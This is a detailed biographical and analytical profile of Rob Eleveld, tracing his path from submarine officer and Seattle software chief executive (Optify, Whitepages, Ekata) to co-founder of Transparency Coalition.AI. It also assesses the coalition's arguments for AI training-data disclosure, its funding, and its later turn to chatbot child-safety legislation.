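# Rob Eleveld: from software executive to co-founder of Transparency Coalition.AI

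## Education, the Navy and a career in software, to 2023

Rob Eleveld is the co-founder and chief executive of Transparency Coalition.AI (the coalition), a Seattle nonprofit that lobbies US state legislatures for laws on artificial intelligence. He and Jai Jaisimha, an engineer and fellow entrepreneur, started it in 2023, initially to make AI developers disclose what data their models are trained on. Before that, Eleveld had been a submarine officer and then spent about 25 years in software, most of them as chief executive of a series of small and mid-sized Seattle companies.

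### The Navy, Stanford and a first job in sales

Nearly everything on record about Eleveld's early years comes from biographies that he or his employers published. According to the Transparency Coalition's *About us* page, he comes from Grand Rapids, Michigan, earned a bachelor's degree in engineering sciences at Dartmouth College and then spent five years on active duty as a submarine officer, serving aboard USS Batfish, a nuclear-powered attack submarine. He spent three of those years on Batfish, according to the Modern CTO Podcast, which hosted him when he ran the identity-checking company Ekata. Training probably accounts for much of the rest, since Eleveld has said he entered the Navy's nuclear power program, and the Navy trains its reactor officers ashore before sending them to a submarine.

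In 2016 Alex Algard, then Eleveld's boss, told GeekWire, the Seattle technology news site, that Eleveld had "led a 130-person team on a nuclear submarine". This praise seems to overstate his role, because 130 people is about the whole crew of an attack submarine and his official biography lists no command.

After the Navy, Eleveld earned an MBA and a master's degree in manufacturing systems engineering at Stanford. He then took a job selling enterprise software at Onyx Software Corp., which began his business career, according to What Fuels You's *Rob Eleveld*, another podcast profile. None of these accounts gives dates for the degrees or the naval service. The best clue to the timing is Eleveld's remark in From Startup to Exit's *Ensuring Data Transparency for Gen AI models*, a June 2024 interview, that he spent a couple of years in enterprise sales in the late 1990s. If that is right, GeekWire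 overstated his experience by a few years when it introduced him as a 20-year tech veteran in 2012.

### Vykor and Shiftboard

Eleveld co-founded Vykor Inc. in 2000 and led it. The public biographies include little else about the company, and none describes what it sold. The Tech Policy Press biography, *Rob Eleveld*, repeats the coalition's wording, so it doesn't independently confirm these details.

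Vykor probably closed around 2007. In the 2024 interview Eleveld described, without naming them, two companies that he had shut down. He had co-founded one of them, run it for seven years and closed it because it "just didn't work". That company was almost certainly Vykor, which started in 2000 and is the only company in his biographies that he co-founded.

Shiftboard is better documented, at least as a product. It sold online scheduling software to employers who depended on hourly, temporary or volunteer workers. "When you're an hourly worker, your schedule is your life," Eleveld told Reno (2010) in *Log On; Punch In*. Managers posted open shifts, and the system showed them only to people who were free and had the right credentials. A worker claimed a shift with a click, which removed it from everyone else's calendar. Hospitals were early customers because they often need a qualified person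 within the hour. Bumbershoot, the Seattle arts festival, used the software to fill nearly 6,000 shifts a year (Reno, 2010).

Shiftboard launched in 2002, while Eleveld was still at Vykor, so he joined as a hired chief executive. He held the post by December 2010 and had left by early 2012. There is no public record of why he left or how the company was doing at the time.

### Optify

Optify's collapse is the best-documented failure of Eleveld's career, largely because GeekWire repeatedly asked about it. Brian Goffman, a former venture partner at the Seattle firm Madrona Venture Group, and Erez Barak founded the company in 2008. It sold marketing software to businesses and, increasingly, to marketing agencies. The software helped customers rank higher in search results, track website visitors and identify the likely buyers among them.

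Madrona invested $2.75 million in Optify in July 2009, according to Xconomy's *Optify Raises $6.1M More From Triangle Peak, Madrona, and Angels*, and a 2010 round raised another $6.1 million. Eleveld joined around the start of 2012 to run sales and operations, and replaced Goffman as chief executive five months later. Within weeks, the existing investors added $2 million, which Eleveld told GeekWire would go toward sales and marketing. The news item *Optify Raises $2.0M* described that sum as part of a $2.7 million round. The three investments total just under $11 million.

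Optify lasted just over another year. Digital Marketing Depot's *About Optify* lists Eleveld for a May 2013 webcast on where marketing agencies would be in 2014. GeekWire (2013) first reported the company's collapse on August 31, and said the layoffs had happened that week. Accounts of the collapse, including a later one from GeekWire, usually date it to September. Eleveld did not return requests for comment.

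Optify then hired Gerbsman Partners, a firm that winds companies down, to find buyers for its assets and intellectual property, and promised to keep supporting customers in the meantime. According to GeekWire, a former employee blogged that the news came at a company meeting "at the end of one of our highest performing months". Gerbsman later told GeekWire that a sale had gone through but would not disclose the buyer or the price. Eleveld's only public statement was an email confirming that Optify had ceased operations. SharpSpring (2013), a competitor that was signing up Optify's customers, gave the closing date as November 5.

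Customers were unhappy, including John Cofie, a partner at a London marketing firm, who had paid $750 for the software on the day news of the trouble broke. "Companies have certain obligations," he told GeekWire. In the comments under that article, a Seattle consultant asked who had bought the months of sales leads that Optify had held for hundreds of small businesses. Another commenter replied that nobody had. He said that the data belonged to the customers, that Optify had warned them in time to export it, and that the shutdown of the data center destroyed the rest. He did not explain how he knew, and neither Eleveld nor the company addressed the point in GeekWire's coverage.

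Eleveld said in 2024 that the second company he shut down was the "third one" he ran, where the board had brought him in for a turnaround and he "didn't get it all the way" there. This appears to have been Optify, his third post as chief executive, since nothing else in his career fits. He recalled standing in front of twenty-odd employees at each closure and laying everybody off. His next employer, Whitepages, was less frank. In a press release announcing his promotion in 2016, it credited him with transforming Optify from a professional-services business into a software platform, but didn't mention that the platform had closed. Xconomy was already calling Optify a software startup in 2010, two years before he joined. Neither Eleveld's account nor the press release explains why Optify ran out of money.

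### From Whitepages Pro to Ekata

Eleveld was out of work for a month at most before Whitepages, the online directory Algard had started, hired him in late 2013 as vice president of sales for its business division, then called WhitePages PRO. Algard told GeekWire that the company was "placing a big bet" on the division. Eleveld soon became the division's general manager, and he became chief executive of all of Whitepages in September 2016.

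According to the company, the division grew in those three years from a handful of customers to more than 2,000, including Microsoft, Wells Fargo and American Airlines. It also moved Whitepages away from advertising, which had once brought in nearly all of its revenue, and toward subscriptions. Mastercard still gave the customer count as "2,000+" when it described the same business in 2021, so either the later growth came from bigger customers or the figure was out of date.

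The two halves of Whitepages had little in common by then. One ran a website where people looked each other up, mostly in the United States, and the other sold identity checks to online merchants around the world. They separated in June 2019. According to GeekWire, Whitepages Pro became Ekata, with 135 employees and Eleveld in charge, while the consumer site kept the Whitepages name and 32 employees, with Leigh McMillan as its new chief executive. McMillan now sits on the coalition's board. Algard remained chairman of both companies.

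According to his official biography, Eleveld became chief executive in 2016, yet in the 2024 interview he said he ran Ekata "for eight years independently" before its sale in 2021. He seems to be counting from 2013, when he joined the business unit. "Independently" is harder to justify, because Ekata was a separate company for only the last two of those years.

The same biography calls him a "four-time CEO", though he held the title at five companies: Vykor, Shiftboard, Optify, Whitepages and Ekata. The total is four if Whitepages and Ekata count as one job. Optify is then the third, which matches his own account of the failed turnaround.

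### How identity data becomes a fraud score

Ekata sold a service that helped online shops decide within moments whether the person placing an order was genuine. A shop's computers sent Ekata up to five details from the order: name, email address, phone number, physical address and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). Ekata then checked them against two stores of data.

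One store was what the company called its global graph, a record of which details belong together. When it announced the spin-off, Ekata (2019) said the graph had more than 8 billion links, drawn from over 50 sources. If the phone number on an order belonged to someone with a different name, the graph would show the mismatch. The other store was a log of queries from Ekata's customers. The company used it to work out when a given detail had last appeared and how often it had appeared recently, which it called velocity. If an email address that no merchant had seen before Monday appeared on forty orders by Wednesday, the log would show the sudden increase even if the graph showed no mismatch.

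Machine-learning software turned these signals into scores and risk indicators. It returned them in under a tenth of a second, according to Whitepages Pro (2019), and the merchant's own fraud model combined them with whatever else the merchant knew about the buyer. Human reviewers could use another version to check doubtful orders. Whitepages Pro (2018) described that version's screen as a list of matches and mismatches beside a map of the distances between the phone, the addresses and the IP address.

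This is predictive AI, machine learning that outputs a score or a forecast, such as the likelihood that a payment is fraudulent. Generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, produces text, images, sound or video. Both learn from examples such as text, images and records, known as training data, but they need very different amounts of it. A fraud model makes one narrow kind of prediction, so it can learn from a bounded set of records about transactions and identities, while a chatbot meant to discuss any subject needs a far wider range of examples. Eleveld's hands-on experience was with predictive AI. In 2024 he estimated that it made up about 80% of the AI in use.

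He draws two lessons from Ekata, and they matter because he later built much of his case for regulation on them.

Eleveld told From Startup to Exit that in the year Mastercard bought Ekata, the company had revenue of $67 million or $68 million and spent $11 million, roughly 16% of revenue, on licensing data. Only salaries cost more. The data bill was about five to seven times what Ekata paid Amazon for computing, which would put computing at around $2 million. Ekata was therefore an AI business that routinely paid for its data and that Mastercard still wanted to buy. Eleveld gave these figures from memory, and Ekata was a private company.

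Ekata used its licensed records both to help train its models and to look people up for paying customers, and Eleveld did not split the $11 million between the two uses. A developer who trains a chatbot on a licensed novel is not selling lookups in that novel. The example does show that a company that needs a lot of data can pay large licensing fees, but it is weaker evidence of what training data alone ought to cost.

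The other lesson is about tracing errors. Eleveld said that whenever Ekata's scores were wrong in Southeast Asia or Europe, the reason was that it had less training data on fraud there than in the United States, so the company asked customers in those regions for more. This explanation is plausible, and the problem is common in machine learning, though it somewhat undercuts the "unparalleled global coverage and accuracy" that Ekata advertised in 2019. Eleveld was describing how the company traced a pattern of bad scores to a gap in a whole region's data. It is much harder to trace one wrong answer to the particular records behind it, even for a small model.

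### Whose data it was

Both companies dealt heavily in personal data. In 2016 Whitepages advertised access to more than 250 million personal identities. In June 2019, the month of the split, an Illinois woman named Stephanie Lukis brought a lawsuit over this kind of data. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2020), Judge Gary Feinerman described a search for her name that returned her age range, a phone number, current and past addresses and her relatives, all for free. Paying customers could also get cell phone numbers and sections on criminal, financial and legal history. Goldman (2020), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Protect Advertising “Background Reports” on People*, repeated an allegation that the underlying database took in more than two billion records a month.

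Lukis complained that the free preview used her identity to advertise the paid report without her written consent, which Illinois law forbids. She did not object to the paid report itself. Whitepages answered that many people share a name, that the information was publicly available and that its website was a "digital book", which the law exempts. Feinerman was not persuaded, noting that the exemption covers original works and that the Supreme Court had long ago found nothing original in the printed white pages. His ruling let the case go on without deciding who was right, and Whitepages settled. Bloomberg Law's *Whitepages $4 Million Privacy Settlement Gains Initial Approval* (2022) put the number of consumers at roughly 49,000, which works out to about $80 each before any fees.

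It is unclear how much responsibility Eleveld bears for this. The plaintiffs sued the company, not him, and the settlement covered searches from May 7, 2019 to January 2022, according to Top Class Actions (2022). He left for Ekata about five weeks into that period. But Whitepages was already selling consumer subscriptions when he became chief executive, and it kept selling them during the nearly three years he ran the whole company. A similar suit against Whitepages, which has little to do with Eleveld, is ongoing. A federal judge in Seattle let it proceed in mid-2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whitepages Users Advance Misappropriation Suit Over Teaser Ads* (2025).

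The lawsuits were about the consumer site. Ekata sold only to businesses, so most of the people in its files would never have heard of it. In a privacy notice for Europe, Ekata (2019) acknowledged that it had no direct contact with the people whose data it processed. It relied on its customers and data suppliers to inform them, and on contracts in which those firms promised they had done so. It could keep details sent by merchants for up to three years, partly to improve its own algorithms. For most of this it invoked "legitimate interest" rather than asking for consent. EU data protection law lets a company process personal data on this ground if its reasons outweigh the person's rights, and Ekata argued that fighting fraud met the test. People could ask to see their data, correct it or, in some circumstances, have it erased.

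Ekata's *Security and privacy* said that individual rights were "always top of mind", and catching fraud is among the most respectable uses a company can make of personal data. Still, Ekata's system was opt-out at best, whereas Eleveld and Jaisimha told GeekWire in 2024 that they wanted the use of personal data in AI to be opt-in. Eleveld came close to distinguishing the two cases in the 2024 interview. He said that names, addresses, phone numbers and emails are 1% or less of the personal information now at stake, compared with the location trails and health clues that a phone reveals. Those four items are most of what Ekata handled, though he was criticizing Google at the time, not defending Ekata.

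### The sale to Mastercard

On April 19, 2021, Mastercard (2021) announced that it would buy Ekata for $850 million. It wanted Ekata's identity checks for its own fraud-prevention business, at a time when the pandemic had pushed much shopping online. The deal closed on June 9, according to Ekata (2021) and Katten, the law firm that represented some of the sellers. The price was more than twelve times Ekata's annual sales, based on the revenue Eleveld remembers.

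Eleveld stayed for two years to integrate Ekata into Mastercard, as the deal required. That commitment ended in the summer of 2023, and the nonprofit began soon afterward.

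## How and why Eleveld and Jaisimha founded the coalition, 2023–2024

Eleveld began to worry about generative AI around the time his commitment to Mastercard ended. By about June 2023 he was thinking about it a good deal, he told From Startup to Exit. He brought it up with Jaisimha around a campfire, on a camping trip that both families often join. GeekWire places the conversation on Whidbey Island, north of Seattle. About a week later, Jaisimha emailed him to suggest they sit down and talk more about it.

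Before starting an organization, Eleveld looked for a board to join or some other place to help, but he came to think that nobody was explaining AI to state lawmakers in person and helping them write bills. He did not name the groups he had considered.

Eleveld dates the launch to October 2023, as does *A call for AI data transparency* (Gillam, 2024), a University of Washington profile of Jaisimha. Tax data on Siviq's page *Transparency Coalition Action Fund* show a first tax year that began slightly earlier, on September 14. The founders probably registered the organization in September and began work under its name in October.

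### What each founder brought

Jaisimha knew the technology better. He finished a doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of Washington in 1996, where he worked on statistical pattern recognition, a forerunner of today's machine learning. He then worked at Microsoft, Amazon, AOL and RealNetworks, and founded or helped lead four start-ups that used machine learning. These included Appnique, an advertising software company, and Hitch Works, which applied language models to employees' skills and careers and which ServiceNow bought in 2022. In September 2023 he became an affiliate professor in his old department. The position put him in touch with researchers on responsible AI, whom he introduced to Washington legislators.

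Eleveld brought money, and he had run organizations and spent years buying data. Jaisimha approached the problem as an engineer. He told GeekWire about "sloppy" data collection and overblown promises, and he traced both deepfakes and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) to training data. Eleveld talked more about who should set the rules.

Eleveld's reasons were partly personal. After four chief executive posts he didn't want another for-profit job, and he described the coalition as a return to the kind of service he had done in the Navy. He also thought that lawmakers had done nothing while social media spread, and that this hands-off approach had failed. As evidence he pointed to the 41 attorneys general who were then suing Meta. This is a decent argument for acting early on AI, but it offers little guidance on what to do, since a list of training data would not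 have fixed social media.

He also compared technology with financial services, which he knew from the payments business. He said governments regulate finance because "there's a lot of people that'll do bad things" otherwise, and that technology now touches people's lives more than finance does, with far less oversight. The Transparency Coalition's *AI Transparency For the Greater Good* extends the comparison to construction, food, drugs and aviation. But regulators in those industries do more than ask for disclosure; they also inspect, license, and can take products off the market. If the comparison holds, it supports much stronger regulation than the founders were asking for in 2024.

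### The "AI policy marketplace"

Eleveld explains the coalition's job in terms of supply and demand. In what he calls the "AI policy marketplace", copyright holders, parents, researchers and labor groups all want rules, which have to come from legislators, attorneys general and agency officials with very little time. He says members of 40 of the 50 state legislatures have one staffer each, who is "basically a scheduler". That figure is rough, but it fits the usual count of about ten full-time legislatures.

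The coalition would fill the gap by teaching people the basics of how AI works, one or two at a time, and by writing language for bills. In June 2024 Eleveld said that Jaisimha had written about half the language in one of the California bills they were backing, but he did not say which one.

AI companies also want things from legislators, and they can afford lobbyists who bring their own draft language. An overworked legislator who accepts text from a nonprofit could just as easily accept it from Google. That probably strengthens the case for a group like the coalition, but it makes the founders look less like neutral teachers. Jaisimha said that lawmakers were hungry for "impartial" advice, and that the coalition got meetings more easily because it was a nonprofit without corporate funding. The coalition was still promoting bills, even though it had no software to sell.

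The approach produced a modest early result in March 2024, when Washington's governor signed a law creating a state AI task force. Gillam reports that the coalition had pushed for the task force's agenda to include regulation of training data.

### The case for disclosing training data

The founders' argument starts with a label for AI models, which Eleveld compared to the nutrition panel on a cereal box. A developer would state whether the model's training data included personal information or copyrighted work, whether that work was licensed, and broadly where all the data came from. Testifying for AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure bill, Eleveld said that "all key stakeholders deserve to understand" what goes into these models, according to the Transparency Coalition. The coalition's *Input Safeguards* sums up the case as "garbage in, garbage out" and argues that customers who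 know nothing about the inputs can't make an informed choice about the product.

Others reached similar conclusions independently. *Towards Standards for Data Transparency for AI Models* (2024), the proceedings of an expert meeting, supports minimum disclosure standards for developers. One participant, Dr. Jernite, argued that tests of finished models were too immature to guarantee trustworthy results, so anyone deciding whether to use a model needed to know about its training data. This seems the best argument for a label, because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of copyright.

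A cereal label works because it gives measured amounts of nutrients whose effects are fairly well understood, but nobody can say with much confidence how adding a little more Reddit text would change a chatbot. The labels of the big chatbots would also look alike, since each would list personal information, copyrighted work and much of the public internet. The effect on developers may matter more than the effect on readers. Eleveld argued that companies will think harder about collecting personal information if they have to declare it, because the declaration could bring lawsuits.

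The founders expected a business in outside audits to develop to check developers' disclosures, like the SOC 2 reviews that software companies buy to vouch for their security. Without audits, the public has only the developer's word. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026) that large developers were already getting around one disclosure requirement.

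Eleveld told GeekWire that if developers have to license training data, "it becomes part of your cost of goods", and they will buy only what they need. His model was Ekata, which had a large data bill. A label alone wouldn't create that expense, because a developer could disclose that it had used a million books and still pay for none of them, unless copyright law made it pay. Eleveld thought the law was obvious. He said there were 150 years of business history on copyright, and "somehow it doesn't apply to Sam Altman", the head of OpenAI.

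Judges have found it less obvious. In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Four months later, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a chatbot on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. The same week as Alsup's ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but largely because the authors had offered weak evidence of harm to their market, and he suggested that other authors might win.

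On Alsup's reasoning, a developer only has to buy one copy of a book to train on it, and that price is far too low to make anyone build a smaller model. The case weakens Eleveld's argument for licensing but supports his argument for disclosure, since the $1.5 billion settlement depended on where Anthropic got its copies.

Eleveld and Jaisimha also argued that paying for data would lead to narrower and safer models. Eleveld's example was a model built to detect pancreatic cancer, not to answer every question ever asked. Jaisimha said that no single model needs to both summarize Shakespeare and analyze protein chemistry. He had seen start-ups from the university's Institute for Protein Design generate their own synthetic data, because the web had nothing they could use.

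General-purpose models have improved so much since then that this is now the weakest part of the case. In July 2024, Google DeepMind used systems built for mathematics to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, general-purpose language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold, and such models have since gone far beyond school contests. Breadth seems to help with a lot of specialist work. Purpose-built models are still useful for some work, such as protein design, but a developer no longer gives up much by building a general-purpose model.

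The economics may not favor narrow models either. A data license is often closer to a fixed cost than to a cost of goods, because the developer pays for the data once, however many customers the model has. The natural way to recover a large fixed cost is to sell one product to as many people as possible, which means selling a general chatbot.

Eleveld also expected narrower models to be easier to fix, because a developer could trace bad outputs back to bad inputs, as Ekata had done with its regional gaps. Careful selection of data does help, but a language model predicts plausible text, so it can write a false sentence even if all its training data was true. Eleveld went further and said that when a chatbot tells someone to commit suicide, the cause is "loss of control of your training data", "pure and simple". But a chatbot's response to a person in distress also depends on later training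 that shapes its behavior and on the safeguards around it, and a list of data sources would reveal little about either.

### Three objections

Shirish Nadkarni, one of the podcast's hosts, asked whether it was already too late, since the big developers had trained their models. Jaisimha replied that developers start from scratch whenever they improve a model, so they can choose their data anew each time. He overstated this, because many releases are existing models with further training. But developers build new base models fairly often, and a disclosure rule could apply to those.

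Developers may also say that their sources are trade secrets. Eleveld answered that the real secrets are in how a company selects and processes its data, and that companies can hardly call all their sources secret when they have announced licensing deals with companies such as Reddit. The second argument is weak, since a company can publicize one supplier and have good reasons to hide another. The first is better, provided the label stays general. But Jaisimha also wanted people to be able to check whether a model had used their data and ask for its removal. That would require a searchable record of individual works and people, which would reveal much more than a cereal-style label.

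The hardest objection is that licensing costs favor large firms, and the founders didn't answer it directly in 2024. Eleveld argued that the lack of rules hurts small firms, because a big developer could take a start-up's training data and leave it with nothing worth buying. That may be true, but the start-up would still have to pay for its own data. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Google paid $10 million for the internal records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including millions of employee emails, for use with its Gemini models. That is nearly as much as Ekata's data cost for a whole year, but a very small expense for Google.

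The Spirit sale also shows that a developer can meet one of two demands the founders tend to make together without meeting the other. Google paid for the data, as Eleveld says developers should, but the flight attendants' union still objected because the airline was selling messages that its workers had written.

### Why they started with the states

By June 2024, Eleveld and Jaisimha had briefed about 25 congressional staffers, mostly in the Senate. But Eleveld doubted that Congress could pass even a mild AI bill, whereas states move faster and copy each other. The founders began with Washington State, where they live, and California, where legislators have more staff and often a background in technology. Both states are also home to many of the companies they wanted to regulate. They hoped to work in eight or nine states in 2025, both Republican and Democratic.

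Eleveld's main example of copying was privacy law. He said that 17 states had passed privacy acts, many of them modeled at first on California's. States did copy a model, but it was probably Washington's rather than California's. *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation* (Kaste, 2026) reports that more than 20 states have adopted laws modeled on a bill that Washington legislators introduced in 2019, though Washington itself still hasn't passed one. Privacy advocates generally consider that model friendlier to business than California's, so states don't always copy the strictest version.

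Nadkarni raised the usual objection to this strategy, that companies have to track different rules in every state. Eleveld largely agreed, but he saw that burden as useful. He said that if eight or ten states pass laws, even the industry will prefer a single federal standard, which puts pressure on Congress to act.

His own example doesn't support this very well. Seventeen states was already about twice his threshold, yet the federal privacy bill he had some hope for, the American Privacy Rights Act, did not pass before that Congress ended. State AI legislation is certainly a patchwork now. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots alone and describes an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape". Yet in September 2026 Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, was still writing to congressional leaders to ask for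 checks on AI development, according to KIRO 7's *Wash. AG Nick Brown calls for checks on AI development from Congress* (2026). Pressure from the states can also backfire, because industry may want a federal standard that displaces state laws and puts little in their place.

### Two organizations and their money

The coalition is legally two nonprofits. The founders first set up a 501(c)(4), now called the Transparency Coalition Action Fund, which can lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. In April 2024 they added a 501(c)(3), Transparency Coalition AI, which does research and public education. Donations to it are tax-deductible, but the law limits how much it can lobby. Eleveld said he hadn't known the difference between the two types of nonprofit beforehand.

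Eleveld and his wife put up the initial seed money, he told GeekWire in an episode from March 2024, when the founders were starting to look for grants. The amount isn't public. The Action Fund took in $250,000 in its first three and a half months, and most of that was probably theirs, though the public version of the filing leaves out donors' names. Siviq has tax data for both organizations through 2024:

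| Organization and period | Gifts received | Spending | Pay to Jaisimha | Pay to Eleveld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Fund, September–December 2023 | $250,000 | $120,820 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Action Fund, 2024 | $200,000 | $259,902 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Transparency Coalition AI, April–December 2024 | $435,000 | $268,310 | $80,000 | $0 |

The 2024 filings list Eleveld at 40 hours a week across the two organizations, so he was working full time without pay. The 501(c)(3) also paid three consultants about $60,000 for fundraising and grant writing, and reported that their work raised no money that year.

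The coalition's filing gives one clue to who gave the $435,000. A charity of this kind must report the amount by which each large private donor's gifts exceed 2% of its total support, a threshold of about $9,184 in this case. The coalition reported an excess of $816, exactly what a single gift of $10,000 would produce. If the filing is right, the other $425,000 came either in smaller gifts or through organizations that the rule exempts, such as other public charities. These include sponsors of donor-advised funds, which wealthy people often use for giving, so the money could still have come from a few individuals.

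Jaisimha said in 2024 that the coalition took no corporate funding. The Transparency Coalition's *Support us* page adds that donors have no influence over its positions and come from varied political and business backgrounds. Nonprofits may legally keep their donors' names private, but doing so is slightly awkward for a group that wants AI developers to reveal their sources. The only outside funder on public record is the Hug Morenz Foundation for Media Literacy, which gave $32,500 in 2025, according to Grantable's *Transparency Coalition Ai*.

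## Leading and speaking for the coalition, 2024–2026

### The task force and AB 2013

The only evidence that the coalition influenced Washington's AI task force law of March 2024 is its own claim. Gillam reported the claim in a profile for Jaisimha's university department, which quoted Jaisimha but no legislator. By July 2025, according to the coalition's Bluesky account, the task force was discussing two proposals on the coalition's subjects, AI disclosure and training data.

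Eleveld took a more visible part in California, where he testified in Sacramento in the spring of 2024 for AB 2013, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin's bill to require disclosure of training data. He told the Assembly's privacy committee that the requirements were "not heavy-handed" and would not hold back small businesses, and he warned against repeating the "missteps and inaction" of social media's early years. The committee approved the bill 8–1, according to the Transparency Coalition.

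Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013 that September. Since January 1, 2026, anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system has had to post a summary of its training data. The summary covers where the datasets came from, roughly how large they are, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include copyrighted work, personal information or synthetic data. The bill Eleveld testified for covered AI models generally, so it would probably have applied to a fraud model like Ekata's, but the final law leaves out predictive AI.

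His reassurance about small businesses was a little optimistic. The law does not exempt small companies, and it can apply to a start-up that only fine-tunes (further trains) someone else's model. But a summary takes little effort to write, and the law sets no penalty of its own.

It is unclear how much of the text of AB 2013 came from the coalition. Eleveld said Jaisimha had written about half of one California bill, and he may have meant AB 2013, but the coalition's own summary credits Irwin with crafting it. The coalition did produce a form for complying with the law, the Data Declaration, which has sixteen fields for each dataset. It calls the form the only template that is "fully compliant" with AB 2013. That seems wrong, because the law also requires developers to disclose whether and why they cleaned or processed the data, and the form has no field for this.

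At the end of December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took the industry's main objection to court. It sued California, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets and that the law compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on. The early disclosures suggest that both sides expected too much of the law. OpenAI's, for example, describes broad kinds of sources, such as public web pages and licensed material, without listing individual datasets. Neither a competitor nor a novelist who wants to know whether the company used her book would learn much from that.

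### On stage and in the press

In May 2024 Eleveld joined a panel before more than 200 people at the Nordic Innovation Summit in Seattle. According to the Transparency Coalition's *TCAI argues for AI openness and accountability at 2024 Nordic Innovation Summit* (2024), there was little disagreement that AI needed guardrails. Mary Snapp, a Microsoft vice president, said large language models needed some. Joseph Williams of the state commerce department thought companies should want guardrails because clear legal limits would spare them lawsuits.

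Eleveld was more combative. He said that state privacy laws were "being run over roughshod by OpenAI", and accused the company of having "just deleted" two datasets of books used to train an earlier model. "Why? They wanted to hide something," he said. The deletion had only just become public, through a lawsuit by authors, but it was not recent. OpenAI said it had deleted the datasets in 2022 because it no longer used them. Its motive was disputed, and the coalition's own write-up said more cautiously that OpenAI "may have" deleted the books because it had no permission to use them.

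He also told the audience that HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, doesn't stop Google or Facebook from learning that someone visited an abortion clinic or a cancer center. This is broadly right, but Washington state had passed the My Health My Data Act to fill that gap, and most of it had taken effect less than two months earlier. Eleveld then said that language models were taking in this information. The coalition's account of the talk includes no evidence for that, and a company can collect location data for advertising without training a chatbot on it.

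Most of his press statements are milder. In October 2024 he told Pluribus News, which covers state legislatures, that people needed to be able to trust "what's going into these models" and to know what was real. "These are reasonable guardrails," he said. The Transparency Coalition (2024) said it was drafting model bills and looking for sponsors in more than half a dozen states.

Eleveld returns most often to the subject of social media. On an undated podcast about its effects on young people, he said the country had gone along hoping "Big Tech would do the right thing", and that this was "an abject failure", according to the Transparency Coalition's *Rob Eleveld on the Gen Z Diplomat podcast*. He doesn't seem to write much himself. Tech Policy Press has a contributor page for him, but his public views appear almost entirely in interviews, testimony and press releases.

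### Running the coalition

Eleveld is chief executive and sits on the boards of both the 501(c)(3) and its lobbying arm, the 501(c)(4). In May 2025 the Transparency Coalition (2025) announced four new directors. Three joined the 501(c)(3): Christy Johnson, who ran a consulting firm; Yoko Miyashita, chief executive of the cannabis site Leafly; and McMillan of Whitepages. Miyashita is the most obvious fit because, as the top lawyer at Getty Images, which licenses photographs, she had led an antitrust campaign against Google on behalf of creators. McMillan is an odder choice for a group that wants companies to get people's consent before using their data, since she was still running Whitepages, a website where strangers can look people up.

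The fourth, Casey Mock, joined the board of the lobbying arm alongside the two founders. He had led Amazon's state and local tax policy for four years, then worked for the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of social media and AI companies. He was advising Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* blames smartphones and social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health.

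In late 2025 the Transparency Coalition listed six people besides the founders: an editorial lead, three technical advisers (two of whom also worked on policy), a fundraising adviser, and a marketing adviser. It publishes a legislative update nearly every Friday and a monthly newsletter, and it tracks AI bills in all 50 states.

Eleveld usually speaks for the organization in its press releases, while Jaisimha does much of the testifying. He testified for California's SB 942, which requires large AI companies to label generated images, video and audio, and for SB 11, a bill against deepfake abuse. He also represented the coalition at Washington's hearings in January 2026. The split makes sense given their backgrounds, but it isn't strict. Eleveld testified for AB 2013, and Jaisimha also gives interviews, including one to Shift, a center-right politics podcast.

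### From training data to chatbots

At the start of 2025, the coalition added product liability to its priorities. Eleveld said in the announcement that AI developers have the same "duty of care" as any other manufacturer (Transparency Coalition, 2025). This is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others, and the coalition wanted state laws to apply it explicitly to AI developers.

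The announcement's main example was a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who killed himself after becoming obsessed with a Character.AI chatbot. Liability law fits a case like this much better than a list of training data would, because a court can examine the whole product, including how the company tested it, what the company told parents and what the chatbot did when a child was in distress.

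The coalition expected AI companies to rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, but Character.AI argued free speech instead. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed, including claims that treated the chatbot app as a product. The parties settled in January 2026 without a final ruling on the legal questions.

The coalition then made children its main focus. Over the summer of 2025 its posts covered a survey in which 72% of American teenagers said they had used AI companions, a second lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, this time against OpenAI, and a warning to AI companies from 44 attorneys general. The coalition also changed the standard description at the foot of its press releases. In May it described itself as "dedicated to advancing transparency, accountability, and public understanding" of AI. By October it was "focused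 on protecting children, consumers, and democracy", and the description no longer mentioned transparency except in the organization's name.

That October the Transparency Coalition (2025) counted nearly 600 AI bills introduced in 45 states during the year, of which 73 had become law in 27 states. Eleveld called 2025 "the year AI harms became tangible, especially AI chatbot and deepfake harms". Fifteen states had passed laws on deepfakes and four (California, Maine, New York and Utah) on chatbots. The coalition's announcement did not list training-data disclosure, the founders' original cause, among its themes or notable laws, although the coalition had expected several states to consider versions of AB 2013.

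The new focus probably reflects what legislators would pass as well as what worried the founders. A parent doesn't need to understand machine learning to object to a chatbot that flirts with a 13-year-old. Eleveld pointed out that Republicans and Democrats both vote for laws against this kind of harm. It is also much easier to describe than the harm from an undisclosed dataset.

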